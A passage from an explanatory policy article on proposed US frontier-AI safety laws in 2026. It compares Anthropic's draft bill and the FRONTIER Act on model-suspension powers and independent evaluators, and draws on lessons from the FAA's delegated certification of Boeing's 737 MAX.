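Calvin thought that passing Anthropic's draft would leave the public less protected than it is under existing law. He objected most to the combination of ending states' power to suspend a model and letting the federal government do so only after meeting a very high bar. Ketan Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, called the draft "astonishingly bad", while Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it "pretty reasonable". Bullock praised its rules on evaluators' access to information but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

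Several critics quoted Anthropic's own statement, made in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that Congress should not override state law without a sufficiently strong federal one. Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote the state's AI safety law, questioned whether the draft met that standard, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, raised the opposite concern, that a lower threshold for frontier systems could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, as *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports. If the draft keeps the framework's financial tests, very few start-ups would be large enough to be covered.

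Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied on 18 October in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces on his blog, thezvi. He promised to rewrite the section on state law so that states keep a role in setting evaluator standards and regulating how a laboratory shuts down a model. He agreed that it was probably time to reconsider the harm limits, which came from California's law, and said the company was working on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". But he defended the need for a court, because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials could abuse it. He added that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

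After what happened in June, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. Bullock agreed that someone who distrusts the executive branch might reasonably limit its emergency powers. Mowshowitz answered that officials must be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing the case, because some AI disasters cannot be undone.

A court can act quickly, though. Under the workplace-safety law that Cimino cited as a comparison, a judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without hearing from the company. The greater obstacle in Anthropic's draft is how much the department has to prove. Allowing a judge to suspend a model for a few days on reasonable suspicion, then hear both sides, would protect Anthropic from another 18-day shutdown without leaving the public exposed for weeks.

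Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. If so, it would not protect developers from another letter like Lutnick's, although the draft reportedly bars other agencies from suspending a model.

### What happened when Boeing checked its own aircraft

Aviation shows the risk of a regulator relying on people the manufacturer pays. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs but lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on its behalf. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

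Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In its final report in September 2020, the House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had known for years that pilots might not react in time. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated, and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the agency knew. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these representatives said they had felt undue pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA engineers did not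 fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash.

The FAA also had an estimate like Tarn's 5%. In December 2018, weeks after the first crash, it estimated that an uncorrected MAX fleet could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Because that risk was spread over several decades, no single week looked especially dangerous. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came three months later. An official who waits for a danger to become imminent can easily make the same mistake.

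The comparison with Boeing is inexact because its checkers were its own employees, whereas the AI evaluators would work for separate firms and would not depend on the developer for promotion. But the FRONTIER Act might leave evaluators with only a handful of very large clients, and a firm that gets $30 million of its $40 million in revenue from one developer cannot easily afford to lose that client.

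Congress tightened the aviation rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturers' employees who act for it, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them. The agency must also examine a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates decisions on critical design features. But an expert panel appointed under that law found in 2024 that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their pay.

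The FRONTIER Act borrows several safeguards of this kind. Evaluators would need a licence, have access to unredacted records and report directly to the government, and officials could order extra assessments. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether evaluators remained independent. Fathom, a nonprofit that developed this model of independent verification and takes no money from AI developers, supports the bill. Anthropic's draft has fewer controls on the evaluators, though Baker Botts says it would protect whistleblowers, which the FRONTIER Act does not.

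Neither draft reserves the most dangerous tests for the government, whereas the FAA must now keep some design decisions for itself. The FRONTIER Act forbids payments that depend on the result of the yearly audit, but leaves the equivalent rules for licensed evaluators to the Under Secretary. Both drafts would also let the developer choose its own evaluator. A fairly cheap improvement would be for the government to collect a fee from every developer, pool the money as the FDA does, and assign the evaluators itself. Tarn would then pay for the work but could not threaten an evaluator with the loss of a contract.

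### Auditors first, standards later

The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on auditors the companies hire, but it has no legal force. The Associated Press notes that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" in the industry. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

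The companies will therefore sign contracts a month before they know the minimum standards. A careful company could have its auditor start by collecting records and add the standards to the contract in February, but a less careful one could agree to a narrow review now and resist changing it later. The standards also concern the companies' own controls, and do not obviously require auditors to be skilled or independent.

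The FRONTIER Act has a better order, with rules first, then licences and then contracts, but it might take more than two years to produce a regular report. The accord should put auditors inside the companies within weeks. If the companies give them access, the auditors could learn a good deal in the meantime, and their findings could improve the standards. But the accord gives no official the power to act if an auditor finds something alarming.

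### Where the bills stand in December 2026

None of these proposals has become law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act beyond its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Anthropic had not released a final version of its draft by late October.

In September Semafor described the Senate bill as the only one with a real chance before 2027. It has since stalled, at least partly over the power to block models, if a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)* is right. According to that report, Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department continuing power to block models and wanted companies to disclose their risks publicly.

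The House bills, like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, will lapse in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In October the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants strong requirements for third-party evaluation, and that Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk.

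Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for a frontier safety law but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided government. Democrats would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a Trump veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if every member voted.
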